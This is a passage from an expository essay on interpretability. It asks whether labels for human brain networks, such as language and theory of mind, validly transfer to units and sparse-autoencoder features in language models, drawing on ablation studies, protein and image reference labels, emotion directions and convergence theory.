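They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Five tasks tested formal competence, such as subject-verb agreement and the plurals of made-up nouns, and five tested functional competence, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. Mahowald and colleagues, who proposed this hypothesis, define formal competence as the computations that take place in the human language network. If models are organized similarly, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and little with circuits for functional tasks.

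The overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either, was small everywhere. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks or mixed pairs. Two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, scored 0.43. Simple arithmetic and a task about which year comes later both count as formal reasoning, but their circuits overlapped little in the one model where the team could compare them.

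A second measure, in which the researchers ran each task using the circuit for another, separated formal and functional tasks more clearly. A formal task's circuit preserved a median of 11% of the performance on another formal task, and a functional task's circuit preserved 14% on another functional task. When one task was formal and the other functional, the figures were 1% and 5%, depending on which type supplied the circuit. Hanna and colleagues defend this measure because it gives more weight to the most important connections, whereas overlap counts them all equally. But 11% is still too low to suggest that formal tasks share a single mechanism for grammar.

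Their formal tasks may have been too varied to share a single set of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) used a localizer approach like AlKhamissi's and found shared units for a narrower group of tasks. A label such as "agreement" might then fit a set of units for which "language" is too broad.

### Double dissociation and the mathematics units

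If an ability fails when researchers remove some units, the ability may just be fragile, and those units may have no special connection with it. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs one task but spares another, and damage to part B does the reverse. For example, some people cannot recognize faces but can recognize objects, while the patient CK had the opposite problem. If recognizing faces were simply harder than recognizing objects, CK's condition should not occur.

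AlKhamissi's language units do not pass this test. The team acknowledges that a model without them can't understand the question, so it fails every task given in words. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the work was done, AlKhamissi asks whether a model that also accepts images could still identify objects or do mathematical reasoning without those units.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the other two localizers more strictly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also take in images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units that a localizer ranked highest and compared the damage to performance with the damage from zeroing the 1% with the lowest activation or a random 1%. They tested theory of mind on three sets of false-belief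 questions and mathematics on three other sets, two of which include images.

Across these tests, removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing the controls, though removing the bottom units did on one mathematics test. Contrary to what the two labels imply, when the team swapped the localizers, removing the units that responded more strongly to hard sums than to easy ones reduced performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

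The bottom units may be a poor control. A layer's outputs can be negative, so the lowest activations could be large negative numbers, and setting them to zero would be a large change. This would help explain why zeroing the bottom units did damage, but zeroing random units also did about as much harm as zeroing the top ones.

The result for the hard sums is also less strange because the multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task, and false-belief questions can be difficult too. But this doesn't explain why the theory-of-mind units, which the team found using material about false beliefs, mattered less for false-belief questions than the units found with hard sums.

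### Units selected for their effect on the answer

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, obtained a much more brain-like result without a localizer. They wrote or adapted 46 tasks and assigned each to the human brain network they expected to support it: the language network, the multiple-demand network, the theory-of-mind network or a network for reasoning about physical objects. The six models were larger than AlKhamissi's, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

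Every item comes in two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each unit in the hidden part of a layer, the team estimated

influence = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activity. Suppose that a unit's activity is 2.0 after "The keys" and 0.5 after "The key", and that each additional 1.0 of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its estimated influence is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A unit that responds strongly to plurals but has no effect on the verb scores zero, although a localizer comparing plurals with singulars would select it.

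For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of units with the most influence, which is 1,311 to 2,523 units per model. By the measure that Hanna's team used, the overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 units per task, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 units, and two in different domains about 120. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even grammar and social reasoning have some influential units in common. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps grouped the tasks roughly by the four domains.

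The team then took the units found with one task and, while the model did another task, replaced each unit's value with its value from the other version of the same question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. The supplement's averages for the six models are slightly closer together, at 23.5 and 2.7. The results for each domain show to what extent these are double dissociations.

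| Domain | Own units, other tasks in the domain | Own units, tasks in other domains | Other domains' units, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language dissociates from the other domains in both directions, and so does formal reasoning. The evidence is much weaker for social reasoning, the domain a team would most like to label. Disabling the social reasoning units lowered accuracy on other social tasks by about twice as much as disabling units from other domains did, but neither of the two comparisons was statistically significant.

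Han and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single question about how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. One model still got the physics right without its language units, but it made grammar and spelling errors. When they removed its physical-reasoning units instead, it wrote correct English but drew wrong conclusions about the rubber band. They zeroed the top 5% of units here, instead of swapping the top 0.1%.

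Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the grouping. When the team clustered the tasks by sentence meaning alone, they recovered the four domains only about half as well. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after controlling for similarity in meaning, though less strongly than after controlling for shared words. The team also analysed GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others, and found hardly any grouping among the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the grouping depends on being able to solve the problems. However, GPT-2 mostly favoured the same answer for both versions of a question, so a method based on the difference between the two answers would have detected little, whatever caused the grouping in the larger models.

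### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, returned to localizers with far more material. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items based on four earlier brain-imaging experiments, and built eight localizers from these items.

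Some of these contrasts are much more closely matched than the original one. In a published example of AlKhamissi's stimuli, the false-belief story follows a family going home from a ball game, while the contrasting story is about how old books portray a country's economy. A unit that responds to people could respond differently to the two without any information about beliefs. In one of the new localizers, both conditions use the same story about a game in which a computer glitch turns a fair offer into an insulting one. The conditions differ only in the question, which asks either what the angry player believes or how much money he ends up with.

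Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the selected units in 20 models. This lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than zeroing the same number of unselective units did, but the difference was small. On the scale of their statistical model, the total effect was 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, of which 0.06 and 0.07 were beyond the control. Most of the drop apparently came from zeroing that many units of any kind. The extra effect came mainly from three of the eight localizers. These did not include the localizer built on ironic and deceitful remarks, which seems closest to pragmatics, and the team calls this puzzling.

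The ablations also didn't cleanly separate social reasoning from other abilities. They didn't credibly lower scores on general language tests, but their effect on pragmatics wasn't credibly larger than their effect on those tests. Scores for keeping track of objects in boxes fell about as much as scores on the social tasks. Anyone following a false-belief story also has to remember where objects are, so "tracks what is where" is a serious rival to "theory of mind" as a name for these units. The researchers describe their evidence for shared social mechanisms as suggestive, which seems right.

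### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that no single difference explains the conflict. The main ones are in the table.

| Study | What gets a unit or connection selected | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Its response to a contrast (top 1%) | Zero |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Its response to a contrast (top 1%) | Zero |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Its response to a contrast (up to 1%) | Zero |
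| Hanna and colleagues | Its influence on the answer (enough for 85% of performance) | Swap |
| Han and colleagues | Its influence on the answer (top 0.1%) | Swap |

Selecting units by influence is probably the most important difference. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that few features both track a kind of input and promote the matching output, so a contrast between two kinds of story may select many units that the model hardly uses to answer. Selecting by influence avoids this, but it makes a successful ablation less surprising, because the researchers chose the units for their estimated effect on similar questions.

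A localizer with ten stories per condition is also very noisy. Choosing the top 1% of units always produces 1,311 units in Llama 3 8B, even if no unit distinguishes beliefs from photographs. Jamaa's team used the same twenty stories as AlKhamissi's team and called the small set a weakness. Tsvilodub's team used 100 items per condition and kept only units that passed a significance test, which may be why it found an effect beyond that of the controls.

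The type of ablation affects the size of the drop more than its pattern. In one of Han's models, with the same units each time, swapping lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points, zeroing them by 8.5 and setting them to their mean by 6.2. On social tasks, the drops were 5.6, 1.5 and 1.9 points. Each drop was larger than the drop in other domains. Swapping lowers accuracy more because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, whereas the other methods mostly remove evidence. If zeroing well-chosen social units lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, a study with noisier selection could easily miss the effect.

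Zeroing language units doesn't have to disable a model's other abilities. When Han's team did it, scores on tasks in other domains fell by only 0.7 points, whereas AlKhamissi's models could no longer do anything in words. The two teams zeroed different kinds of units. AlKhamissi's are the outputs of whole layers, and each output is a running total to which every earlier layer has added. Han's are units inside a layer, before their contribution is added to that total.

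The two teams also used different tasks. Jamaa's team tested false beliefs, in stories and conversations. Most of Han's nine social tasks are about emotions, norms and relationships, often based on a single sentence. In one, the model must judge whether Ali believes a candle is in the bakery after seeing it there, which doesn't require distinguishing a false belief from the facts. Han's team also used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. Both results might therefore be right, but about different abilities. Model size is less likely to explain the difference, because some of Jamaa's models were as large as most of Han's.

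Han's figures may explain why Hanna's team saw so little grouping by overlap. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of units, overlap within domains was more than four times the overlap across them, but when they kept the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times. A circuit that must preserve 85% of performance needs many weakly influential parts, and these seem to be the ones that unrelated tasks share. Han's domains also contain some very similar tasks, including three on agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows, which raise the average overlap within a domain.

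To find out which difference matters, a team could use Jamaa's false-belief tests on Han's models, select one set of units by response and another by influence, and apply all three kinds of ablation to both sets.

### Whether success supports the name or only the grouping

If a larger study confirms Han's result, including for social reasoning, that would be evidence that certain tasks depend on the same units, but it would not establish that language models, like people, have a theory-of-mind network.

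The overlaps and accuracy drops form a table with a row and a column for each of the 46 tasks. The researchers test whether the values are higher within groups than between them. Renaming the four groups "words", "symbols", "objects" and "people" wouldn't change any of the values or significance tests. The analysis can therefore show that the grouping is right, but not which of two names for a group is right.

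They can't show which of two theories of the brain region is correct either. If the right temporoparietal junction turned out to redirect attention, Premise 2 would be false, but Han's table would not change, because it uses no measurements from that region. A localizer depends on the brain research only for its choice of stimuli. A unit that passes the false-belief localizer could still track people or attention, because the contrast between the stimuli doesn't separate these from false belief.

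Even the claim that the grouping mirrors the brain is partly untested. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks, and that they assigned such tasks to networks based on general knowledge of each network. They also suggest using models to predict which human network a new task will engage, which would be a good test. If the models grouped a new task with physical reasoning, and scans then showed that it engages the physical-reasoning network, the similarity between the two groupings would be hard to dismiss. It still wouldn't show that the model and the brain do the task in the same way, which Mahowald's definition of formal competence requires because it refers to the computations themselves.

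The grouping of units is useful even without the name. A team can use a double dissociation to predict which abilities an edit to the model is likely to damage together, and it can describe the units by the tasks that fail without them.

The team in the running example could try this with feature 812. Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, so this part of Hanna's objection matters less here. The team would ask the model where Anna thinks the keys are and, in matching stories, where an old photograph shows them. If removing feature 812 spoiled only the answers about Anna, and removing some other feature spoiled only the answers about the photograph, the model would be handling the two kinds of question differently. Feature 812 could still be about people instead of beliefs, since only the question about Anna involves a person. Asking what Anna is wearing would help show which label fits.

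## Reference systems other than the brain

Studies of brains and models rarely show whether a wrong label comes from a mistake about the brain region or from a difference between the region and the feature. Some other reference systems can show this, because hardly anyone disputes their labels. If features still get wrong labels from those systems, disputed reference labels are only part of the problem.

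### Protein databases

A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids, much as other language models predict words. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small model of this kind, ESM-2, and got 10,240 features for each of its six layers. They matched the features to Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the parts of each protein that, for example, bind a metal or form a known structure. They scored each feature against 433 kinds of annotation with

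F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active. In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 for some annotation, both in the proteins used to find the match and in a separate set. No layer had more than 46 single units that did so. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched the biological annotations, though hundreds still matched particular amino acids.

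Even when a feature matches a good label well, the label can be too broad or too narrow. One feature is active at just two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It gets a perfect score for that label because a region counts as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. Three other features received the label for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of receptors. Only one is specific to that family (F1 of 0.998). The other two also respond to similar barrels in other proteins.

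Some apparent feature errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One labelled feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short sequence shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation. The exception closely resembled the others around that position, and a different database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in it. Simon and Zou also describe a feature with no matching Swiss-Prot annotation, which seems to mark where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule. They used it to suggest binding sites that the database lacks, but nobody has yet confirmed them. In a follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) report at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database of protein shapes.

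Not every mismatch is a discovery. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested a feature of the DNA model Evo 2 that its developers had associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Across 80 bacterial genomes, the feature marked the known prophages cleanly in some but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. The team also reviewed by hand 305 regions that at least two models had flagged as viral but that the reference data did not list. They judged 22 likely to be viral and another 92 possibly viral. Many of the rest were probably other kinds of mobile DNA that resemble prophages, so "prophage" may be too narrow a name for what the models detect.

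Protein labels can also be wrong. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked database labels for 37 well-studied enzyme families. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors for most of them, but in three databases that depend mainly on software, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across groups of related families. The software usually labels a new protein by finding a similar one and copying its label, which is a label transfer argument within biology. In one of these databases, 85% of the errors gave the protein a more specific function than the evidence supported.

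Biologists can find errors in enzyme labels without using a language model. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes laboratory tests of 122 enzymes chosen to represent one class. Some did not catalyse the reaction named in their label, and the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the class might be mislabelled. No comparable test exists for the claim that a patch of cortex performs theory of mind.

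Another advantage of protein labels is that people are unlikely to misread them. A peptidase is an enzyme that cuts up proteins. People take the label "peptidase" to mean that a feature detects these enzymes, not that it cuts up proteins itself, and the match supports only the claim about detection.

### Labelled images

When a vision unit is labelled "horse", the label describes the images that activate the unit, rather than the unit itself. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces automatic naming of vision units back to Network Dissection, which compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with objects that people have outlined and labelled. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only labels for whole images. For each label, INVERT calculates the probability that a random image with the label activates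 the unit more than a random image without it. It then picks the label with the highest probability, or a combination such as "dog or llama".

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output units of image classifiers, where the correct label is known because each unit stands for one class. In three models it named 73% to 87% of these units correctly, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. Units inside the network have no known correct label to compare with.

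Units can get the wrong names even when the labels are ones anyone can check, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to 123 units of one model, using two collections of labelled photographs. For 60 of the units, the two collections produced very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

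La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) give a more extreme example in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. When they used the collection that had produced "pool table" to label a model trained only to tell bird species apart, the best-matching labels included "pool table" and "car". The annotators had labelled the pool tables correctly, but the method picks the best label on its list even if the right one isn't there. InterPLM's cut-off left more than 80% of features without a Swiss-Prot label, which is less satisfying but much safer than always assigning one.

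A longer list helps. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that seemed to respond to shop windows but had been labelled "trade name" because the list contained nothing closer. After they added shops and shop windows to the list, the new label fitted the unit's activity better. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) adds names automatically, starting from the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A language model proposes further names, an image generator draws examples, and the method chooses the name whose pictures activate the unit most. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, the language model had proposed the chosen name for 25% of units.

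Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some names by editing photographs. Removing the volcano from a picture reduced the activity of a "volcano" unit almost to zero. This is better evidence than a correlation because the rest of the scene stays the same. But the editing software sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, so a surprising result could mean that either the name was wrong or the edit was bad.

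### Emotions and psychiatric symptoms

Psychologists have no agreed list of emotions for researchers to use. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) describes two families of theory. Basic-emotion theories treat emotions as separate kinds; Paul Ekman counted six and Robert Plutchik eight. Dimensional theories, such as James Russell's, treat an emotion as a position on continuous scales, chiefly valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from subdued to activated). *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) mentions a third view, that emotions are concepts people construct. The same feature could therefore be called "fear" or "unpleasant and activated", much as the face area could be named after a category or a position on a scale.

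*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports finding internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers commonly find a direction for an emotion by comparing a model's activations on text that conveys the emotion with its activations on neutral text and text that conveys other emotions. They must choose the list of emotions first, so the method can't show that the list is the right one.

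Once researchers have a set of these directions, they can find the axes along which the directions differ most and compare those axes with people's ratings of valence and arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) did this for two open models. Valence matched the main axis, as it had in Claude. The correlation for arousal had been 0.66 in the original work. In the open models, it was at most 0.21 with one set of stories and at least 0.43 with stories written by Google's model Gemma. A weak correlation could mean that the model doesn't organise emotions by arousal, that the stories hardly vary in arousal, or that arousal is a poor way to describe emotions. Changing the stories made a large difference, so they probably explain much of the weak correlation here.

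Steering experiments haven't favoured either family of theories. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared valence and arousal directions with directions for six single emotions in a Llama model. Steering along valence cut sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from 78% to 47%, while the best single emotion (disgust) cut it by only 11 points. But single emotions worked at least as well as arousal for changing how often the model refused requests. Even if one kind of direction had worked better throughout, that wouldn't settle the dispute about people, because a direction can be useful for controlling a model whether or not human emotions are organised that way. The Luo Lab at Stanford similarly calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

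People can agree that a passage sounds frightened without agreeing on what fear is. If "fear feature" means only that the feature is active on such passages, a few readers can check the label, and psychologists' disagreement about fear hardly matters. The disagreement matters a great deal if the label is supposed to describe a state of the model, and readers are tempted to interpret "fear" this way, though not "peptidase".

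Psychiatric labels raise the same problem. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose twelve symptoms of depression and mania in opposed pairs, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity. They trained an SAE with an additional objective that trained each of twelve features to detect one symptom in labelled sentences. This guaranteed that each symptom would have a feature, though the feature could have detected it badly. The features did track the intensity of the symptoms expressed in text, and steering them generally changed the models' decisions as expected in simulated social situations and games.

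Lee and colleagues tested the network theory of mental disorder, in which symptoms persist because they cause one another. They had each model answer 30 questions about its symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, they showed the model only its previous answers to the other 29. They amplified one feature for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. Activity spread mainly to other symptoms of the same diagnosis, and much of it continued after the amplification ended.

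This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that a model with 29 gloomy answers in its context may produce a thirtieth to match. Lee and colleagues discuss this possibility among others, and argue that such explanations either complement theirs or fit the data less well. A useful control would repeat the experiment with two groups of opposed traits unrelated to psychiatry, such as those of formal and casual writers. If those traits also spread within their group and persisted, the clinical names would add little to the explanation.

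### Descriptions written by another language model

A language model can describe a feature without a fixed list of labels. Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 of their protein features, then had it predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the actual activations was 0.72. The predictions were almost as good for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly, so written descriptions can cover features that the database has no entry for. But Claude also received the database's information about each protein, so the accuracy of the predictions isn't due to the descriptions alone.

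The score also depends on which examples researchers test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active only on pets. If researchers test only the images that activate the unit and count how many fit the description, "animal" scores as well as "pet". If they test only images that fit the description and count how many activate the unit, "dog" scores as well as "pet". A sound measure should give "pet" the highest score.

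They tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of the correct labels, or adding as many wrong ones as there were correct ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed reliably. The one that INVERT uses failed because it scores narrow names too highly. A common way of scoring descriptions of language-model features, which takes half the examples from the strongest activations and half at random, failed because it scores broad descriptions too highly. Simon and Zou's test proteins also included far more strong activations than a random sample would, so their 0.72 may be too high for the same reason.

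The results for LINE depend heavily on the choice of measure. Its names scored 0.95 on average in a test of telling pictures drawn to fit the name from other pictures, where guessing gives 0.5. Across ordinary photographs, the correlation between a unit's activity and how well each photograph fitted the name was only about 0.05, though this was still the best overall result of the four methods compared. Another model judged the fit, and its mistakes would lower the correlation. But the names probably describe what activates a unit most strongly much better than they describe the rest of its activity.

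A label that accurately predicts when a feature is active may not predict the feature's effect on the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that few of their features scored high on both activity and effect. Simon and Zou tested the effect directly for features related to glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in proteins like collagen. Three of their features are active on this repeating pattern. When they amplified these features at one glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were amplified. "Repeating glycine" therefore describes both when the three features are active and what they do, while "glycine" would have suggested the wrong effect. Simon and Zou say that such tests are much harder for more complex biological concepts.

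### What makes a reference system sound

| Reference system | Who assigned the labels | Check without the model | What a failed match may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein databases | Curators, or software that copies from similar proteins | Laboratory test | A gap in the database, a wrong name or an error by the model |
| Labelled images | People who tagged photographs | Look at the picture | Often hidden, because the unit gets the nearest label on the list |
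| Emotions and symptoms | Researchers, using a psychological theory | Readers can judge the text, but not which theory is right | A fault in the texts, the theory or the model |
| Written descriptions | Another language model | None, since each description is about this feature | A bad description, or a feature with several meanings |

Borrowing labels is risky even if nobody disputes them. For example, "pool table" is a bad label for a unit in a bird classifier, even though it is a good label for a photograph. Undisputed labels do make mistakes easier to find, because a researcher who sees a mismatch can check the label and look for the fault elsewhere.

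Most importantly, someone must be able to check a sound reference system's labels without using the model. The system should also cover the kind of material that the model learned from, and the matching procedure must be able to return no label. Each label needs close alternatives, both broader and narrower, or "animal" will be mistaken for "pet". Finally, it helps if readers can't easily mistake a label for a claim about what the feature does. Brain atlases do badly on most of these points.

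For feature 812, the team could make a better reference system from its own stories. Readers would mark each false belief, surprise and embedded clause, and other readers would check the marks. The team would add stories in which each of these occurs without the others, and leave the feature unnamed if none of the marks predicted its activity well. This would test the atlas's label against other candidates, one of which might fit better.

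## The conditions under which a borrowed label is a valid explanation

Features can get the wrong names even from protein databases and labelled photographs, where most of the reference labels are correct. Knowing what every brain region does would therefore establish only premise 2 of the label transfer argument, and better statistics would establish only premise 1, that the feature matches the region. The conclusion also needs premise 3, that a feature shares the function of a region whose activity it matches. The best reason to believe premise 3 is that systems facing the same problem often arrive at the same solution.

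### The case for convergence

Sharks and dolphins evolved separately but have similar shapes, because few shapes move quickly through water. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed something similar for neural networks, which they called the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, so any two that succeed are more likely to be alike.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized part of this idea as theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish weak from strong agreement between networks. Two layers agree weakly if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's activations into the other's. They agree strongly if their units can be matched one to one, so that each unit's activity is a rescaled copy of its partner's. A good encoding model is evidence of weak agreement at most, but a label for a single component requires something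 closer to strong agreement.

Under certain conditions, weak agreement at two successive layers forces strong agreement at the earlier one. The proof is easiest to follow for a common kind of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so the graph of its output has a kink at zero. Linear maps can stretch and mix activations but can't remove a kink, so if the units of the two networks had kinks in different places, the next layers would bend at different inputs and no linear map could make them match. The share of units with a matching unit in the other network is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of units whose kinks the task requires. If a task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% have a match. Under stricter conditions, agreement at the last layer also implies agreement at the earlier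 ones.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that brains and artificial networks probably have to converge if both are minimal solutions (roughly, ones without redundant units) to a hard enough task. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether brains and trained networks are minimal, and whether training tends to produce the rare networks to which the theorems don't apply.

These theorems do not cover feature 812. They compare networks that do the same task, whereas the language model predicts text and the volunteers follow a story. They also concern units, but feature 812 is a direction found by an SAE. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the strong agreement holds inside each block but not in the residual stream, the running total that every block adds to. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream.

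The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits feature 812 more closely. It holds that capable networks come to represent the world in similar ways, even if they learn different tasks from different data, because the data come from the same world. Yamins and Nayebi point out that it predicts much weaker agreement than their own theory does.

The evidence for the hypothesis has also weakened. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can score as similar for spurious reasons. Wide layers get positive scores on some measures even when they are unrelated, and deep models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. Correcting for both effects largely removed the trend towards convergence on measures of overall geometry, but models still agreed on which items are each other's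 nearest neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The team compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model, and found that more capable vision and language models also agreed more on those links. Agreement weakened as the team required the distances to match too. The models therefore seem to converge on which things are related, and much less on how closely. This gives some reason to expect that a model and a brain will both group stories about beliefs together, but it doesn't show that they do the same thing with those stories.

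### Different inputs, readouts and mechanisms

A match covers only the inputs that researchers tested. The right temporoparietal junction responds to both stories and films about what people think, but a feature in a text-only model can't respond to films. If "theory of mind" names what the region does across both kinds of input, then feature 812 can do at most the part that involves text.

The same activity can also serve different functions, depending on what the rest of the system does with it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this in a network simple enough to analyse completely. Its hidden layer computes h = W₁x from the input x, and its output is y = W₂h. Changing only the readout, W₂, changes the network's function but leaves every hidden activation the same. Similarly, a feature in a language model could help predict where Anna will look,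 or it could merely help choose the next pronoun.

Networks can also compute the same function with different hidden activations. In a linear network with hidden activations h = W₁x and output W₂h, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its output. In their simulations, how well a regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's depended mainly on which type of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

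They also found that, among all the networks that solve a task, those least affected by random noise in their weights have hidden layers whose pattern of similarities between inputs depends only on the training data. Connections in the brain are noisy, and some training methods favour small weights, which has a similar effect. Brains and artificial networks may therefore represent inputs more similarly than the elephant example suggests.

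*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) identifies a condition under which a version of premise 3 holds. It defines two representations as similar if they are similar on the task of reconstructing the whole input, and derives that they are then also similar on every task whose answer the input determines. A single feature can't reconstruct a story, so this result doesn't cover feature 812. Even where the result applies, it concerns the information a readout could extract, not what the system does with it. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes that measures of representation and measures of function can't generally be expected to correlate.

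Finally, many mechanisms can produce the same response to a test. Dipani and Ratan Murty warn that people may see a shared label such as "face-selective" and assume a shared principle. When they removed the selective units from image models, encoding models could still predict responses in the matching brain regions from the remaining units.

There is also evidence that function sometimes carries over. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in models trained on unlabelled images. Disabling each kind of unit impaired recognition selectively. The labels were therefore informative when read as "is needed for F", although Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the detailed responses of such units differ from the brain's. But Prince and colleagues showed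 that the units were needed by disabling them, which tests function directly and doesn't rely on premise 3.

### Combining the premises

The three premises can each be uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. Let

- c be the chance that the match between feature and region is real and specific
- r be the chance that the region's label is right
- t be the chance that the feature performs F if both of these hold
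- b be the chance that it performs F otherwise.

If c and r are independent, the chance that the feature performs F is

P = crt + (1 − cr)b

With c = 0.7, r = 0.7, t = 0.8 and b = 0.1, this is 0.392 + 0.051, or about 0.44, so the label is more likely wrong than right even though each premise is probably true.

Suppose the team then runs a causal test, changing feature 812's activity and checking whether the model's answer about Anna changes as the label predicts. If a positive result is ten times as likely when the label is right as when it is wrong, the odds that the label is right rise from 0.44/0.56 to about 8, and the probability rises from 0.44 to 0.89. For a feature with no match, which starts at 0.1, the same result would raise the probability only to 0.53.

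| Assumptions | Before the test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Everyone agrees on the region's function (r = 1) | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| The match is probably a coincidence (c = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Function seldom carries over (t = 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| No match at all (b alone) | 0.10 | 0.53 |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured t, which could be high if "performs F" means "responds to F-related input" and very low if it means "computes F". With these figures, settling every neuroscientific dispute over brain regions would raise P only from 0.44 to 0.59, so those disputes matter but are not the main obstacle.

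The calculation also assumes that c and r are independent. A region with clear boundaries may be both easier to match and easier to label correctly, in which case c and r tend to be true together. If each still has a probability of 0.7, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and P anywhere from 0.38 to 0.59.

A more serious problem arises if the causal test shares a flaw with the match. If feature 812 tracks embedded clauses rather than beliefs, that could explain the match, and changing the feature could still disturb the answer about Anna. A positive result would then be more likely even if the label were wrong. If this reduced the Bayes factor from 10 to 3, P would rise only to 0.70. The test therefore needs stories that separate clauses from beliefs.

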